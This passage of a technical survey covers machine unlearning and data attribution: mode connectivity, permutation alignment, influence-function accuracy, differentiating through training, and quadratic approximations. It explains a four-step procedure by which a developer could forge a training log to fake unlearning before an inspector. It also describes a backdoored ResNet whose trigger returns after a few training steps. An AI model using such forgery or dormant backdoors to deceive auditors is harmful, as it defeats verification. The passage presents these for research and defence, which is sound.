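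They also direct this criticism at certified unlearning, where it does not hold. An (ε, δ) certificate limits how much the probability of any set of models can differ between unlearning and retraining. All the models that give a particular answer form such a set, so the same limits apply to the outputs. The certificate does not guarantee that one particular unlearned model will agree with one particular retrained model.

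### Paths between separately trained networks

Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, trained pairs of networks from different random starting weights and measured the error at points between them. Networks partway along the straight line were almost useless. They then looked for a curved path between the same two ends by training the path's bend instead of a network. At each step, they picked a random point on the path, computed the loss there and adjusted the bend to reduce it.

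The table gives test errors, with the highest value found on each path. VGG-16 is an older type of convolutional network.

| Network and dataset | Trained networks | Straight line | Curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 7.0% | 90.0% | 7.0% |
| ResNet-158, CIFAR-10 | 5.7% | 80.0% | 6.2% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 29.9% | 99.0% | 31.2% |
| ResNet-164, CIFAR-100 | 24.4% | 98.8% | 26.1% |

Guessing among ten classes would give an error of 90%. The curve for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 avoids the hill and is about one and a half times as long as the straight line. The existence of such low-loss paths between trained networks is called mode connectivity. Benton, Maddox and colleagues (2021), in *Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling*, later found that multi-dimensional regions of low loss connect many independently trained networks.

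The minima of deep networks are therefore less isolated than the two valleys of the W. But an unlearning method has no slope to follow along a path of nearly constant loss, as in the flat directions of the earlier two-weight example. Garipov and colleagues could find the path only because they already had the networks at both ends.

Those networks also differ in more than the order and scale of their units. When Garipov and colleagues combined the predictions of two ResNet-164 networks that each had an error of 24.4%, the error fell to 22.0%. With three networks, it fell to 21.0%. If two networks choose the same class for an image, averaging their predictions cannot change that choice. The two networks must therefore have disagreed on at least 2.4% of the test images, and probably on many more, since averaging often fails to correct an error when networks disagree.

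Retraining with a new seed would produce disagreements of this kind even on the same data, so comparing an unlearned model with a single retrained one cannot distinguish these disagreements from traces of the forget set. In *Forgetting by Rewriting*, Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) therefore retrain several networks with different seeds and check whether the unlearned model falls within their range. A model outside the range has either kept too much information about the forget set or lost more than retraining would remove. Losing too much can also reveal the deletion.

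### Aligning one network with another

Rahim Entezari and colleagues conjectured in 2021 that most loss barriers between trained networks are due to differences in the order of their units. If the conjecture is right, reordering one network's units can usually move it into the same basin as another, with no barrier on the straight line between them.

Ainsworth and colleagues developed three ways to find such an ordering. The first pairs units that respond similarly to the same inputs. The second uses only the weights. It goes through the layers repeatedly, reordering one layer at a time to match its counterpart as closely as possible while the others stay fixed, and takes seconds to minutes. The third trains the ordering to reduce the loss at the midpoint, which gives the best results but takes much more computation.

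With these methods, the barrier fell to zero for simple networks trained on handwritten digits and for wide ResNets on CIFAR-10. It remained for ResNets of ordinary width. On ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, it fell by 67%. Ainsworth and colleagues also constructed a pair of solutions that no reordering can connect, so the conjecture can hold only for the solutions that training tends to find. The conjecture is practically impossible to refute by experiment, because nobody can try all the orderings.

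Unlearning compares networks trained on different data. In a similar experiment, Git Re-Basin trained two ResNets on CIFAR-100 subsets with different mixtures of classes, aligned them and averaged their weights. The merged network had a lower test loss than either original, but not a higher accuracy.

Several later results qualify the idea of a single basin. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) proves that reordering connects all the minima of certain linear networks, but the proof allows curved paths. According to *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024), the experiments show only that networks can be aligned in pairs, not that each network has one ordering that aligns it with all the others at once. *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) adds that the average of several unaligned networks need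 not lie in any basin.

Transformers need more than reordering. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, use two further kinds of change that leave the function intact. In an attention head, any invertible transformation of the queries can be cancelled by a matching one of the keys, which includes the rotations mentioned earlier. The numbers that pass from layer to layer can also be rotated, if every layer's weights rotate with them. Theus and colleagues trained the alignment on the task itself and measured the barrier as the rise in test loss:

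| Model and dataset | No alignment | Reordering only | Reordering and rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small image transformer, CIFAR-10 | 1.69 | 0.45 | 0.00 |
| Small image transformer, CIFAR-100 | 2.46 | 0.53 | 0.00 |
| Six-layer GPT-2, books | 4.35 | 1.58 | 0.41 |

A barrier of 0.41 is still substantial for a language model, because the worst network on the line gives the correct next token about a third less probability, on a geometric average. These transformers are also tiny by current standards.

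If the conjecture holds widely, separate basins are a smaller obstacle to unlearning than the number of minima suggests, because a method that stays in the original basin may reach a reordered version of the network that retraining would produce. Flat directions would remain a problem. Alignment also can't be used to avoid retraining, since it requires a retrained network to align with.

### Models fine-tuned from one pretrained network

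Random starting weights largely determine which function each unit learns. Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained network skip this random assignment. Their units start in the same order and at the same scale, and fine-tuning is usually short. Kwok and colleagues found that pretraining also usually makes networks more stable.

Fine-tuned models tend to share a basin of low loss. Ainsworth and colleagues cite work by Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues, who achieved the best ImageNet results of the time by averaging the weights of many fine-tuned models. Such averages would perform badly if high loss barriers separated the models. Ainsworth and colleagues also cite a counterexample from Jeevesh Juneja and colleagues, who found fine-tuned models with a loss barrier on the straight line between them.

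Unlearning is easier when the forget set belongs only to the fine-tuning data, because retraining then starts from the same pretrained weights as the original run and probably ends in the same basin. The shared start does harm only if the deletion sends retraining to a different basin. If the forget set was part of the pretraining data, retraining has to start from new random weights, and the advantage of a shared start is lost.

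### Paths between unlearned models

Cheng and Amiri applied the same kind of test to unlearning. They used three language-model benchmarks: TOFU (facts about invented authors), MUSE (news articles and books), and WMDP (questions about dangerous knowledge). They also used three classification tasks, on photographs, drug interactions in medical texts, and statements about images. The unlearning methods ranged from gradient ascent, which raises the loss on the forget set, to negative preference optimisation (NPO), which trains a language model to avoid the forget set's answers.

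Cheng and Amiri looked for paths between models along which performance on the retain set stayed high and the forget set stayed forgotten, and they often found them. In most of their comparisons, both ends of the path were unlearned versions of the same trained model, so they shared a starting point, as fine-tuned models do. They measured a barrier by how far forget-set scores rose above the score at the worse end. The table gives the largest rise for language models of three sizes, measured in billions of weights.

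| Forget set | 1 billion | 3 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of the data | 18.1 | 9.6 | 7.5 |
| 5% | 8.2 | 5.9 | 3.0 |
| 10% | 2.9 | 1.7 | 0.0 |

The barriers shrink as the model or the forget set grows, but Cheng and Amiri report that unlearning also gets worse. A smooth path can connect two models in which unlearning failed.

Differences in training method affected the barrier between models more than differences in random seed. The largest barrier averaged 3.0 between models that differed only in seed. It rose to 8.8 when only one model had received its examples in a planned order, and to 8.1 when only one used second-order optimisation, which takes curvature into account. When both models used a planned order, it was 2.2.

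Models along a smooth path can still differ greatly. On MUSE's news articles, Cheng and Amiri used RMU, a method that disrupts a model's internal response to the forget set. Along one path, the scores for verbatim memory and factual knowledge hardly changed, but a privacy score whose ideal value is zero ranged from +100 to −100.

Cheng and Amiri also followed straight lines from the weights of unlearned models to those of a retrained one. On TOFU, only NPO gave a smooth path on the forgetting scores, although most other methods kept a similar level of general performance. They conclude that the other methods work differently from retraining, relying on earlier research that links straight low-loss paths to shared mechanisms. The usual retrained model for TOFU is fine-tuned from the same pretrained network as the original, so differences in the order of units probably don't explain the barriers.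 Ordinary variation between seeds might explain part of them, and measuring the barriers between several retrained models would show how much.

Behaviour often barely changed until well along the straight line from the original model's weights to an unlearned model's, so forgetting was not proportional to distance. The models stopped reproducing the text before they lost the underlying knowledge.

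### The same weights from different data

Different datasets can also produce identical weights. A one-weight model that learns the mean of its data ends at 2 when trained on 1, 2 and 3. Deleting the 2 leaves 1 and 3, whose mean is also 2. Retraining would give the same weight, so nobody can tell from the weight whether the developer did anything about the deletion.

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, extend this point from the final weights to the whole training run. Suppose a developer tries to prove unlearning with a log that lists the weights before and after each step and the batch of data used. An inspector repeats each step and checks that it leads to the recorded weights, within a small tolerance. A dishonest developer who has the log of the original run can forge a new one without retraining:

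1. Find every step whose batch contained the deleted point.
2. Draw many other batches from the remaining data.
3. Compute the step that each of these batches would have caused, and choose the one that ends closest to the recorded weights.
4. Enter that batch in the log in place of the original.

In the one-weight model, a batch with 1 and 3 has the same slope as a batch with 2 alone, so the forgery is exact. In a network, the match is approximate and improves with batch size, because averages over larger batches vary less. If σ² is the total variance of the update from a single example, a batch of b examples gives an update more than ε from the mean with probability at most σ²/(bε²). With σ² = 1 and b = 1,000, at least 90% of batches give updates within 0.1 of the mean, and any two of those updates are within 0.2 of each other.

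Thudi and colleagues tried the forgery on LeNet5, a small convolutional network, trained on handwritten digits. With batches of 1,000 images, the forged steps ended about 0.000001 from the recorded weights. When they drew replacements from only 1,000 of the 60,000 images, the error stayed below 0.0001, so a forger could claim to have used less than 2% of the data. The errors are small partly because the learning rate of 0.01 keeps each step small. The inspector also returns to the recorded weights before each step, which prevents errors from building up. Someone who trained on the replacement batches without these resets could end with different weights.

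Thudi and colleagues conclude that neither the final weights nor a log can prove unlearning, and that only the algorithm can define it. This rules out any definition based only on whether a model's weights could have come from the retain set. It does not rule out the definition of certified unlearning, because that definition compares the distributions that two specified procedures produce. They argue that forging can also make the distributions match, but this involves changing how batches are sampled during training, which changes the procedure. They accept that certified methods give rigorous guarantees if someone verifies that the developer ran them.

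Later work has examined how easily an inspector could detect a forgery. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) proves that data points whose gradients reproduce a given update are rare, so a random draw is very unlikely to include one unless someone has engineered the data. *zkUnlearner* (2025) develops the kind of verification that Thudi and colleagues called for, using zero-knowledge proofs, which let an inspector check a computation without seeing the private data. It also adds defences against two known forging attacks.

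Weights also contain too little information to determine the correct result of a deletion. If a model's only weight is the mean of its training data, the datasets {1, 3} and {1, 2, 3} both produce a weight of 2. After the 3 is deleted, the correct weight is 1 for the first dataset and 1.5 for the second. A method given only the trained weight and the deleted point cannot determine which is correct. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (2026) shows that, in general, such a method cannot combine a small ε with useful accuracy unless the model has memorised enough about the rest of its data. The convex methods avoid this problem by storing the retain set or a Hessian.

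### A distribution of models, or their outputs

Certified unlearning aims to match the distribution of retrained models, which remains a sound target. This distribution includes every ordering of the units with its proper probability, and it stays well defined when several datasets can lead to the same weights. If a developer publishes the weights, anyone can inspect them, so unlearning has to match this distribution.

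If users receive only a model's answers, matching the distribution of outputs is a weaker and more practical aim than matching the weights. It ignores reordering and rescaling of the weights that leave the outputs unchanged, and experimenters can estimate the output distribution by retraining with several seeds. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) proposes a criterion on outputs partly because definitions based on retraining are generally impossible to audit.

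Alkhatib and colleagues go further and would drop the retrained model as a standard. They would rather have a model that was trained on a person's data but has a statistical guarantee against revealing it than a model that was not trained on the data but might reveal it anyway. Such a guarantee may protect people better against harmful answers, but it does not show that the data's influence has been removed, which is the purpose of a deletion request.

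A score based only on outputs cannot establish that a network has forgotten a deleted input either. In the two-unit network, a developer could add a third unit that responds only to that input and give it an outgoing weight of zero. Every output would stay the same, but the weights would still contain the information. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that the same construction works for any network.

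Their experiment with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 shows the practical risk. The network had learned a backdoor, which made it misclassify any image containing a hidden pattern. Editing one layer reduced the attack's success rate to between 1.5% and 7.8%. But earlier layers still stored the pattern, and one to ten more training steps brought the attack back.

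## Experiments that remove data and retrain: how good are the estimates?

Models with very different weights can give the same outputs, so most experiments on data removal compare outputs rather than weights. Researchers predict how a model's loss on a test example would change if some training data were missing, then retrain without that data to check the prediction.

### How the experiments work

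The studies share a basic design:

1. Train a model on the full dataset and record its loss on one test example.
2. Choose some training points and predict how removing each one would change that loss.
3. Retrain without the point and measure the actual change.
4. Compute the correlation between the predicted and actual changes.

With an influence function, the prediction in the second step is

change in test loss ≈ g_test · H⁻¹g

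where H is the Hessian of the training loss, g is the removed point's contribution to the gradient of that loss, and g_test is the gradient of the loss on the test example. H⁻¹g is the estimated change in the weights, and multiplying it by g_test turns it into a change in the test loss.

Pearson correlation measures how closely the predicted and actual changes follow a straight line. Spearman correlation compares only their rankings. Neither depends on scale, so predictions of 1, 2 and 3 give a correlation of 1 when the actual changes are 10, 20 and 30. A high correlation is enough for finding the most influential training points, but unlearning also needs the size of the change to be accurate.

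The third step can use a cold start or a warm start. Unlearning aims to match a cold start, but most of the early studies used a warm start because it takes much less compute.

### A match on a small network

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought the technique from statistics to neural networks. The Hessian of a large network is too big to invert, but the prediction needs only the product H⁻¹g_test. Koh and Liang approximate this product once for each test example and then multiply it by the gradient of each training point. One of their methods relies on a series that, for a single weight with curvature h, is

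1/h = 1 + (1 − h) + (1 − h)² + …

When the curvature h is 0.5, the terms are 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on, and add up to 2. When h is −0.5, they are 1, 1.5, 2.25 and so on, and grow without limit. The sum therefore doesn't converge when the curvature is negative, unless damping makes it positive. In nearly flat directions, the sum takes a very large number of terms to converge.

The first test used logistic regression on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. For one misclassified digit, the predicted effects of removing each of the 500 most influential training images closely matched the results of retraining.

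Koh and Liang then tested a convolutional network with 2,616 weights, trained on a tenth of MNIST. After 500,000 steps, training had not converged and the Hessian had negative eigenvalues, so they added damping of 0.01. For the 100 most influential images, the Pearson correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.86.

This result shows that an influence function can work without convexity or full convergence. But Koh and Liang retrained from the trained weights for only 30,000 steps, 6% of the original run, so the experiment tested predictions about the effects of a short period of further training. The network was also tiny, and the effects of the most influential points are the easiest to distinguish from noise.

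Koh and Liang isolated the effect of a non-smooth loss by training a support vector machine, a linear classifier whose loss is convex but has a sharp corner. The loss's second derivative is zero on both sides of the corner, so the Hessian contains only the curvature of the penalty, and the influence function greatly overestimated the effect of removing a point. When they kept the same trained weights but computed the influence function with a slightly rounded version of the loss, the correlation between estimated and actual effects rose to 0.95.

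### Failures on larger networks

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tested the method on a range of networks. They began with Iris, a dataset measuring 150 flowers, because the networks for it are small enough for them to compute the exact Hessian. With a squared penalty on the weights, the Spearman correlation was 0.97 for a network with one hidden layer of five units. Without the penalty, the Hessian had no inverse and the correlation fell to 0.51, even with damping. Widening the hidden layer from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers lowered it too.

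They also repeated the experiment on Koh and Liang's small convolutional network. The correlation was again high for the most influential training images, but much lower for images with ordinary influence scores. Even among the most influential images, the correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 depending on the test example.

For larger networks, Basu and colleagues removed the 40 most influential images one at a time. The table gives Spearman correlations for the test image with the highest loss.

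| Network | MNIST, with penalty | MNIST, no penalty | CIFAR-10, with penalty | CIFAR-10, no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | 0.35 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| VGG-13 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

With the penalty, the correlation falls as the networks get deeper. Without it, the pattern on CIFAR-10 is irregular, and two of the networks have higher correlations than they did with the penalty. Each correlation comes from a single test image and 40 removals, so chance accounts for some of the variation. Even worthless predictions would often give a correlation of 0.2 or 0.3, positive or negative.

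On ImageNet, with 1.2 million training images, the correlations were below 0.15 for both test images. This may be due more to the retraining than to the predictions. Basu and colleagues continued training for two epochs without the removed image and, as a check, did the same with all the images. The two extra epochs on all the images lowered the loss on one test image by 0.679 and raised it on the other by 0.066. Changes of that size can hide the effect of removing one image in 1.2 million, so the experiment could not reliably measure the actual change that the predictions were meant to match.

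### Problems with the test

Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, repeated the Iris experiment 50 times for each network size. They found no significant effect of depth or width on the correlation and suggested that Basu and colleagues reached a different result because they reported no statistical tests.

However, Epifano and colleagues changed the experiment by retraining only the last layer after each removal and computing the influence function for that layer alone. Training only the last layer is a convex problem no matter how deep the network is, so their result does not show that depth is harmless when the whole network is retrained.

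On MNIST and CIFAR-10, Epifano and colleagues also found that performance fell sharply as networks grew. They identified two flaws in the usual test that could contribute to this:

- **Correlation can hide large errors.** A network for Iris and one for MNIST both had a Spearman correlation of about 0.85. The predicted changes followed the actual ones closely for Iris, apart from their scale, but differed substantially for MNIST.
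- **A warm start may not stay near the old minimum.** During retraining on Iris, the test loss settled smoothly. On MNIST it jumped up and down, which suggests that the network had left the minimum where the influence function was computed.

They conclude that the evidence does not establish whether influence functions are inaccurate in large networks, because the test itself is unreliable.

### Five sources of disagreement

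Bae and colleagues divided the disagreement between an influence function and retraining into parts and measured each one. They started with a cold start and changed one thing at a time until they arrived at the influence estimate:

1. Retrain from the original initial weights without the deleted point.
2. Start from the trained weights instead. The resulting change in the outputs is the *warm-start gap*.
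3. Add a penalty on distance from the trained weights, which is the effect of damping. This change is the *proximity gap*.
4. Replace the training labels with the trained model's own predictions, so that the model has nothing left to learn from the other points. This change is the *non-convergence gap*.
5. Replace the network and its loss with local approximations, which make the problem quadratic. This change is the *linearisation error*.
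6. Solve the quadratic problem approximately, as Koh and Liang did. This change is the *solver error*.

For each model, Bae and colleagues deleted 20 training points one at a time. The table shows the average distance between the outputs before and after each change. The scales differ between models, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

| Model and data | Warm start | Proximity | Non-convergence | Linearisation | Solver |
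|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, medical records | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Two-hidden-layer network, clothing images | 2.968 | 0.385 | 0.408 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| VGG-13, MNIST | 7.389 | 4.872 | 8.601 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| ResNet-20, MNIST | 4.433 | 4.061 | 4.940 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Two-layer transformer, English text | 57.926 | 30.756 | 61.675 | 5.002 | 3.316 |

The last two errors make up about 0.02% of the sum of the five distances for ResNet-20 and about 5% for the transformer. The approximations in the formula are therefore a minor problem when one point is deleted. Most of the disagreement arises because the formula describes a different procedure from retraining.

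The shape of the loss causes only some of that disagreement. Strong convexity would remove the warm-start gap. It would also remove the need for damping, and so the proximity gap that damping causes. The non-convergence gap would still appear in a convex model if training stopped early, as in the earlier four-number example.

The sensitivity of early training may also account for part of the warm-start gap. The cold-start runs used the original initial weights and, for the length of the original run, the same batch order, but they trained without the deleted point from the start. Kwok and colleagues found that tiny changes early in training can lead a network to a different loss basin.

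Basu and colleagues reported that warm and cold starts gave similar results in their check. Bae and colleagues found that the two gave different results for most of their networks, although the groups used different models and lengths of training.

#### What an influence function predicts in a network

Because the last two errors are small, an influence function closely approximates the result of the fourth step. Bae and colleagues call this the proximal Bregman response function. It is the set of weights that minimises

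average difference from the old predictions − (1/n) · loss on the deleted point + ½λ · (distance from the old weights)²

The formula makes the model worse on the deleted point while keeping its other predictions and its weights close to what they were. In the earlier four-number example of stopping early, it gives 1.28 without damping, the same as the shortcut, while retraining gives 1.73.

Bae and colleagues compared influence estimates with all three procedures for five networks on MNIST. The Pearson correlations ranged from −0.55 to 0.45 with a cold start and from −0.28 to 0.51 with a warm start. With the proximal Bregman response function, they ranged from 0.81 to 0.99.

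In warm-start experiments, a control run removes some of the disagreement between the estimates and retraining. Bae and colleagues continued training twice from the same weights, once with the deleted point and once without it, and compared the two results instead of comparing the retrained model with the original. On four datasets, this raised the Pearson correlation from a range of 0.05 to 0.44 to a range of 0.52 to 0.92. Much of the apparent failure in warm-start experiments therefore came from the extra training.

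The estimates are still useful for some tasks. Bae and colleagues gave random labels to 10% of the training images, then ranked the images by the proximal Bregman response function. The top fifth of the list contained over 80% of the wrong labels. But a developer who has to match a retrained model cannot rely on an estimate that barely correlates with the results of retraining.

Changing the training setup changes the relative sizes of the five parts. Longer training reduces the non-convergence gap, and wider networks have a smaller linearisation error. A stronger squared penalty reduces all five. More damping reduces the linearisation and solver errors but increases the proximity gap. Unlike Basu and colleagues, Bae and colleagues found no strong relationship with depth.

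### Differentiating through the whole training run

An influence function uses only the end of training. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) instead computes how a change in the data would affect every training step.

They first fix the seed, because random variation between runs limits any prediction. If f is the loss after retraining and p is the prediction, the average squared error over many seeds is

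(p − average of f)² + variance of f between seeds

No prediction made from the dataset alone can reduce the second term. Fixing the seed makes that term zero, and the task is then to predict how that particular run would have ended without the data.

The method gives each training point a data weight, which is 1 if the point is present and 0 if it is absent. With the seed fixed, the test loss is a function of these data weights, and the method computes its exact derivative with respect to every one of them:

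1. Compute the slope of the test loss with respect to the final model weights.
2. Go back one training step. Work out how the data weights of the points in that batch affected the step, and multiply by the slope.
3. Convert the slope into one with respect to the model weights before the step.
4. Repeat the second and third steps back to the start of training, and add up the contributions of each training point.

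To predict the effect of deleting a group, the method subtracts the derivatives of its members from the original test loss.

In the earlier example with one training step each on points A and B, let b be the data weight of B. The final model weight is

0.1 + 1.71b for A then B

0.1 + 1.62b for B then A

Setting b to 0 gives 0.1 in both cases, which is exactly the retrained weight that single gradient unlearning missed.

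The prediction is exact here because b appears only once in each formula. If training instead takes two steps on B alone, the final weight is 3.6b − 1.62b², or 1.98 at b = 1. The derivative there is only 0.36, so the method predicts that deleting B would leave the weight at 1.62, but retraining without B would leave it at 0. The method underestimates the change because it extrapolates from a slight reduction in b, which has little effect once the model fits B well, as it does after two steps.

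#### Smooth training

The derivative is useful only if training is smooth in the data weights, meaning that doubling a small change to a weight roughly doubles the change in the test loss. Ilyas and Engstrom acknowledge that many standard training procedures lack this property. If the test loss varies erratically with the data weights, the derivative exists but is a poor predictor of the effect of removing a point completely.

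Developers can often make training smooth by modifying the procedure, but finding the right modification takes work. It is simpler to train for a few hundred steps and treat the resulting weights as a fixed starting point. This probably helps because it skips the most sensitive part of training. However, the method then leaves out any influence the deleted data had during those steps.

#### Results

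Ilyas and Engstrom removed random subsets of the training data, retrained with the same seed, and measured the Spearman correlation between predicted and actual test losses. When they removed 1% of CIFAR-10, the average correlation for a ResNet-9 was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for the best earlier method. They also fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion weights, by training small additions to its weights. Here the correlation was 0.97, while earlier methods did no better than guessing. The predicted losses were also close to the actual losses in absolute terms.

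These results show that networks with non-convex losses can respond almost linearly to small deletions if the seed is fixed and training is smooth. This refutes, as a general claim, Golatkar and colleagues' view that the non-convex loss landscape makes it hard to model how a sample affects the path of training. Ordinary influence functions performed badly largely because they did not follow that path.

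Accurate prediction does not yet provide a practical way to unlearn, for several reasons:

- **Cost.** Each test example takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. Predictions for 500 test examples would therefore cost as much as 1,500 to 2,500 training runs, while retraining costs one. The method pays off only when someone wants to compare many possible deletions.
- **Access to the run.** The developer needs the initial weights, the batch order and the ability to reconstruct every training step.
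- **Random subsets.** The experiments did not test deletions chosen for what they have in common, such as all the photographs of one person.
- **Outputs instead of weights.** The method predicts a loss but does not produce a model. Differentiating forwards through training would give the change in every weight for one forget set, but this also requires a pass through the whole run, so it would save nothing over retraining.

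A correlation of 0.96 also does not certify removal, because it does not bound the error for any particular deletion. Some unlearning methods, including Georgiev and colleagues', therefore use predicted outputs only as fine-tuning targets.

#### A cheaper version

Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, reduce the computation needed when there are many test examples. Because differentiation is linear, one backward pass through training can measure every training point's influence on a weighted combination of many test losses. They make a limited number of these measurements, each requiring a forward and a backward pass, and use them to estimate the influence of every training point on each test loss.

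The SPELL method chooses combinations that give every test example equal importance. The table gives the average Spearman correlations of SPELL and the full method for 500 test examples. The language model has 92 million weights, and the experiment covers only its fine-tuning on short stories.

| Model and share of data removed | 50 backward passes | 100 backward passes | Full method (500) |
|---|---|---|---|
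| ResNet-9, 1% | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.91 |
| ResNet-9, 5% | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| Language model, 1% | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.995 |
| Language model, 5% | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.996 |

Reducing the number of backward passes by four fifths roughly halves the correlation. The reduced version still does better than the alternatives that Chen and colleagues tested with the same amount of compute, but it loses the accuracy that distinguished the original. It still takes far more compute than retraining once.

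The second method, MAGE, did well on one score and poorly on another. With 100 backward passes, it reconstructed the full table of influences for the ResNet with a relative error of 16%, but its correlation at 1% removal was 0.34. That error depends mostly on a few test examples with very large influences, so a method can reproduce those influences and still predict the losses on most other examples poorly.

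In the full method's results, the fine-tuned language model responded almost linearly even when 5% of its data was missing, but the correlation for the ResNet, which started from random weights, fell from 0.91 to 0.78. This fits the earlier evidence that pretrained networks are usually more stable, although the models and datasets also differ in other ways.

### Predicting a distribution of models

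Fixing the seed removes the randomness, but unlearning is defined by the distribution of models that retraining would produce. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, try to predict how that distribution changes. They train several models with different seeds, estimate how each would have turned out without the deleted data, and compare the two sets of results. Their measures include the changes in the output's mean and variance, and the Wasserstein distance, which is how far one distribution has to move to match the other.

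The average prediction across training runs can miss important effects of deleting data. In a small regression problem, deleting one point shifted this average the most. Deleting a neighbouring point shifted it only modestly but made predictions vary much more between runs. For a network trained on data about concrete, the estimated outputs were closer to those of retrained models than the original network's outputs were.

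To predict how each run would change, Mlodozeniec and colleagues follow the effect of a deletion forwards through training. For one weight, let r be the effect so far, h the curvature of the training loss, and g the deleted point's contribution to its slope. Each step changes the effect to

new r = (1 − ηh) · r + ηg

Near a minimum with positive curvature, the first term gradually erases the effects of earlier steps, and r converges to g/h, the influence function. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove that influence functions arise this way, as the limit of differentiating through a long training run, under assumptions that do not include convexity.

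This helps explain when an influence function can work in a network. Training has to spend long enough in a region where the effects of earlier steps fade, but the loss does not need a single minimum. Along a flat direction, as in the earlier two-weight example, h is zero and those effects never fade.

In the double valley, the influence function predicts the new position of each minimum almost perfectly. But it is a derivative, which describes only small movements, so it cannot predict that a run will switch valleys or that the share of runs ending in each one will change.

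### Removing groups and whole classes

The first-order estimate for a group is the sum of the estimates for its members. It doesn't account for how deleting one point changes the importance of the others, so it becomes less accurate as the group grows, even in the simplest convex model.

Suppose a model learns the mean of its data. When a group that makes up a share p of the data is removed, the influence function predicts only a fraction 1 − p of the actual change in the mean. It predicts 99% of the change when 1% of the data is removed, 80% when 20% is removed, and 50% when half is removed. For groups of equal size, every prediction is too small by the same factor, so the predictions still correlate perfectly with the results of retraining.

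This helps explain why correlations for linear models can stay high when large groups are removed. Basu and colleagues cite 2019 experiments by Pang Wei Koh and others on linear models. Influence functions' predictions of group effects correlated strongly with the actual effects, but the absolute errors were often large.

Groups with something in common are harder to predict than random ones. Suppose nine training points are the only ones with a particular feature, such as a word that appears in just nine emails. The feature has its own weight w in a linear model, and each of the nine points contributes a loss of ½(w − 1)². With a penalty of ½w², the trained weight is 0.9. Removing the points has these effects:

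| Points removed | Predicted fall in the weight | Actual fall |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.010 | 0.011 |
| All nine | 0.090 | 0.900 |

The estimate for removing one point is about 10% too small, because the other eight keep the weight almost unchanged. The estimate for removing all nine is ten times too small, because no remaining point supports the weight. With 99 such points, it would be a hundred times too small. The same can happen when a class is removed, because its examples share features that are rare elsewhere in the data.

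The loss in the example is strongly convex, so none of this error comes from non-convexity. A Newton step would be exact for all nine points. In a network, changing curvature and separate basins add to the error.

When Bae and colleagues removed more training data from a network with two hidden layers, the linearisation error, which had been negligible for single points, rose sharply. The warm-start gap also grew, probably because a larger deletion changes the loss landscape more. Ilyas and Engstrom also found that their correlations declined as the share of data removed rose towards 20%, even though their derivatives were exact.

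The effects of removing large groups are easier to distinguish from random variation between training runs, which is why Basu and colleagues suggested removing groups instead of single images from ImageNet. However, first-order estimates are least accurate for these large deletions. The accurate results for networks in these experiments come from small, random deletions, and do not establish how well the same methods would predict the effect of removing an entire class.

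## Simplified networks in which removal can be analysed

If the shape of the loss makes removal hard, removal should be easier in a network with a simpler loss. Researchers have tested this by replacing a network, or its training, with a quadratic or linear approximation, and by using non-linear networks with only two layers.

### Approximating the loss, then the training run

*Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net* (Golatkar, Achille and Soatto, 2019) begins by treating the loss as quadratic. For such a loss, a formula can recover the starting weights and then compute the weights that training on the retain set would have produced, even if training stopped early. In the earlier four-number example, nine gradient steps took the weight from 0 to 3.46. Each step multiplied the distance to the minimum at 4 by 0.8, so dividing the remaining distance by 0.8⁹ recovers the starting weight of 0. Nine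 steps from there towards the retain set's minimum at 2 give the retrained weight, 1.73. If training has converged, the formula reduces to a Newton step.

The formula worked well for a small logistic regression whose training stopped after ten epochs. Over 100 seeds, the unlearned and retrained weights had almost the same distribution.

Deep networks were harder because the Hessian was too large to compute. Golatkar and colleagues used a rough approximation that treats each weight separately. It was too inaccurate for a Newton step, so they skipped that step and only added noise to the weights, with more noise on those that matter less to the retain set. The table gives error rates for a small convolutional network after 100 images from one class were deleted. Lacuna-10 is a set of photographs of ten celebrities.

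| Dataset and images tested | Original | Retrained | Noise added |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, new images | 14.4% | 14.6% | 19.8% |
| CIFAR-10, forget set | 0.0% | 19.3% | 23.3% |
| CIFAR-10, retain set | 0.0% | 0.0% | 8.0% |
| Lacuna-10, new images | 10.2% | 10.3% | 14.5% |
| Lacuna-10, forget set | 0.0% | 15.3% | 8.0% |
| Lacuna-10, retain set | 0.0% | 0.0% | 4.8% |

The noise damaged what the network had learned from the retain set, and the guarantee was weak. For CIFAR-10, the upper bound on the information left in the weights was about 33,400 nats, or 334 nats per deleted image, compared with the 2.3 nats carried by a label from ten equally likely classes.

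Their next method, which Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2020) describe in *Forgetting Outside the Box*, approximates the training run instead. When a pretrained network moves only a little during fine-tuning, its output is roughly linear in the change u from its pretrained weights w₀:

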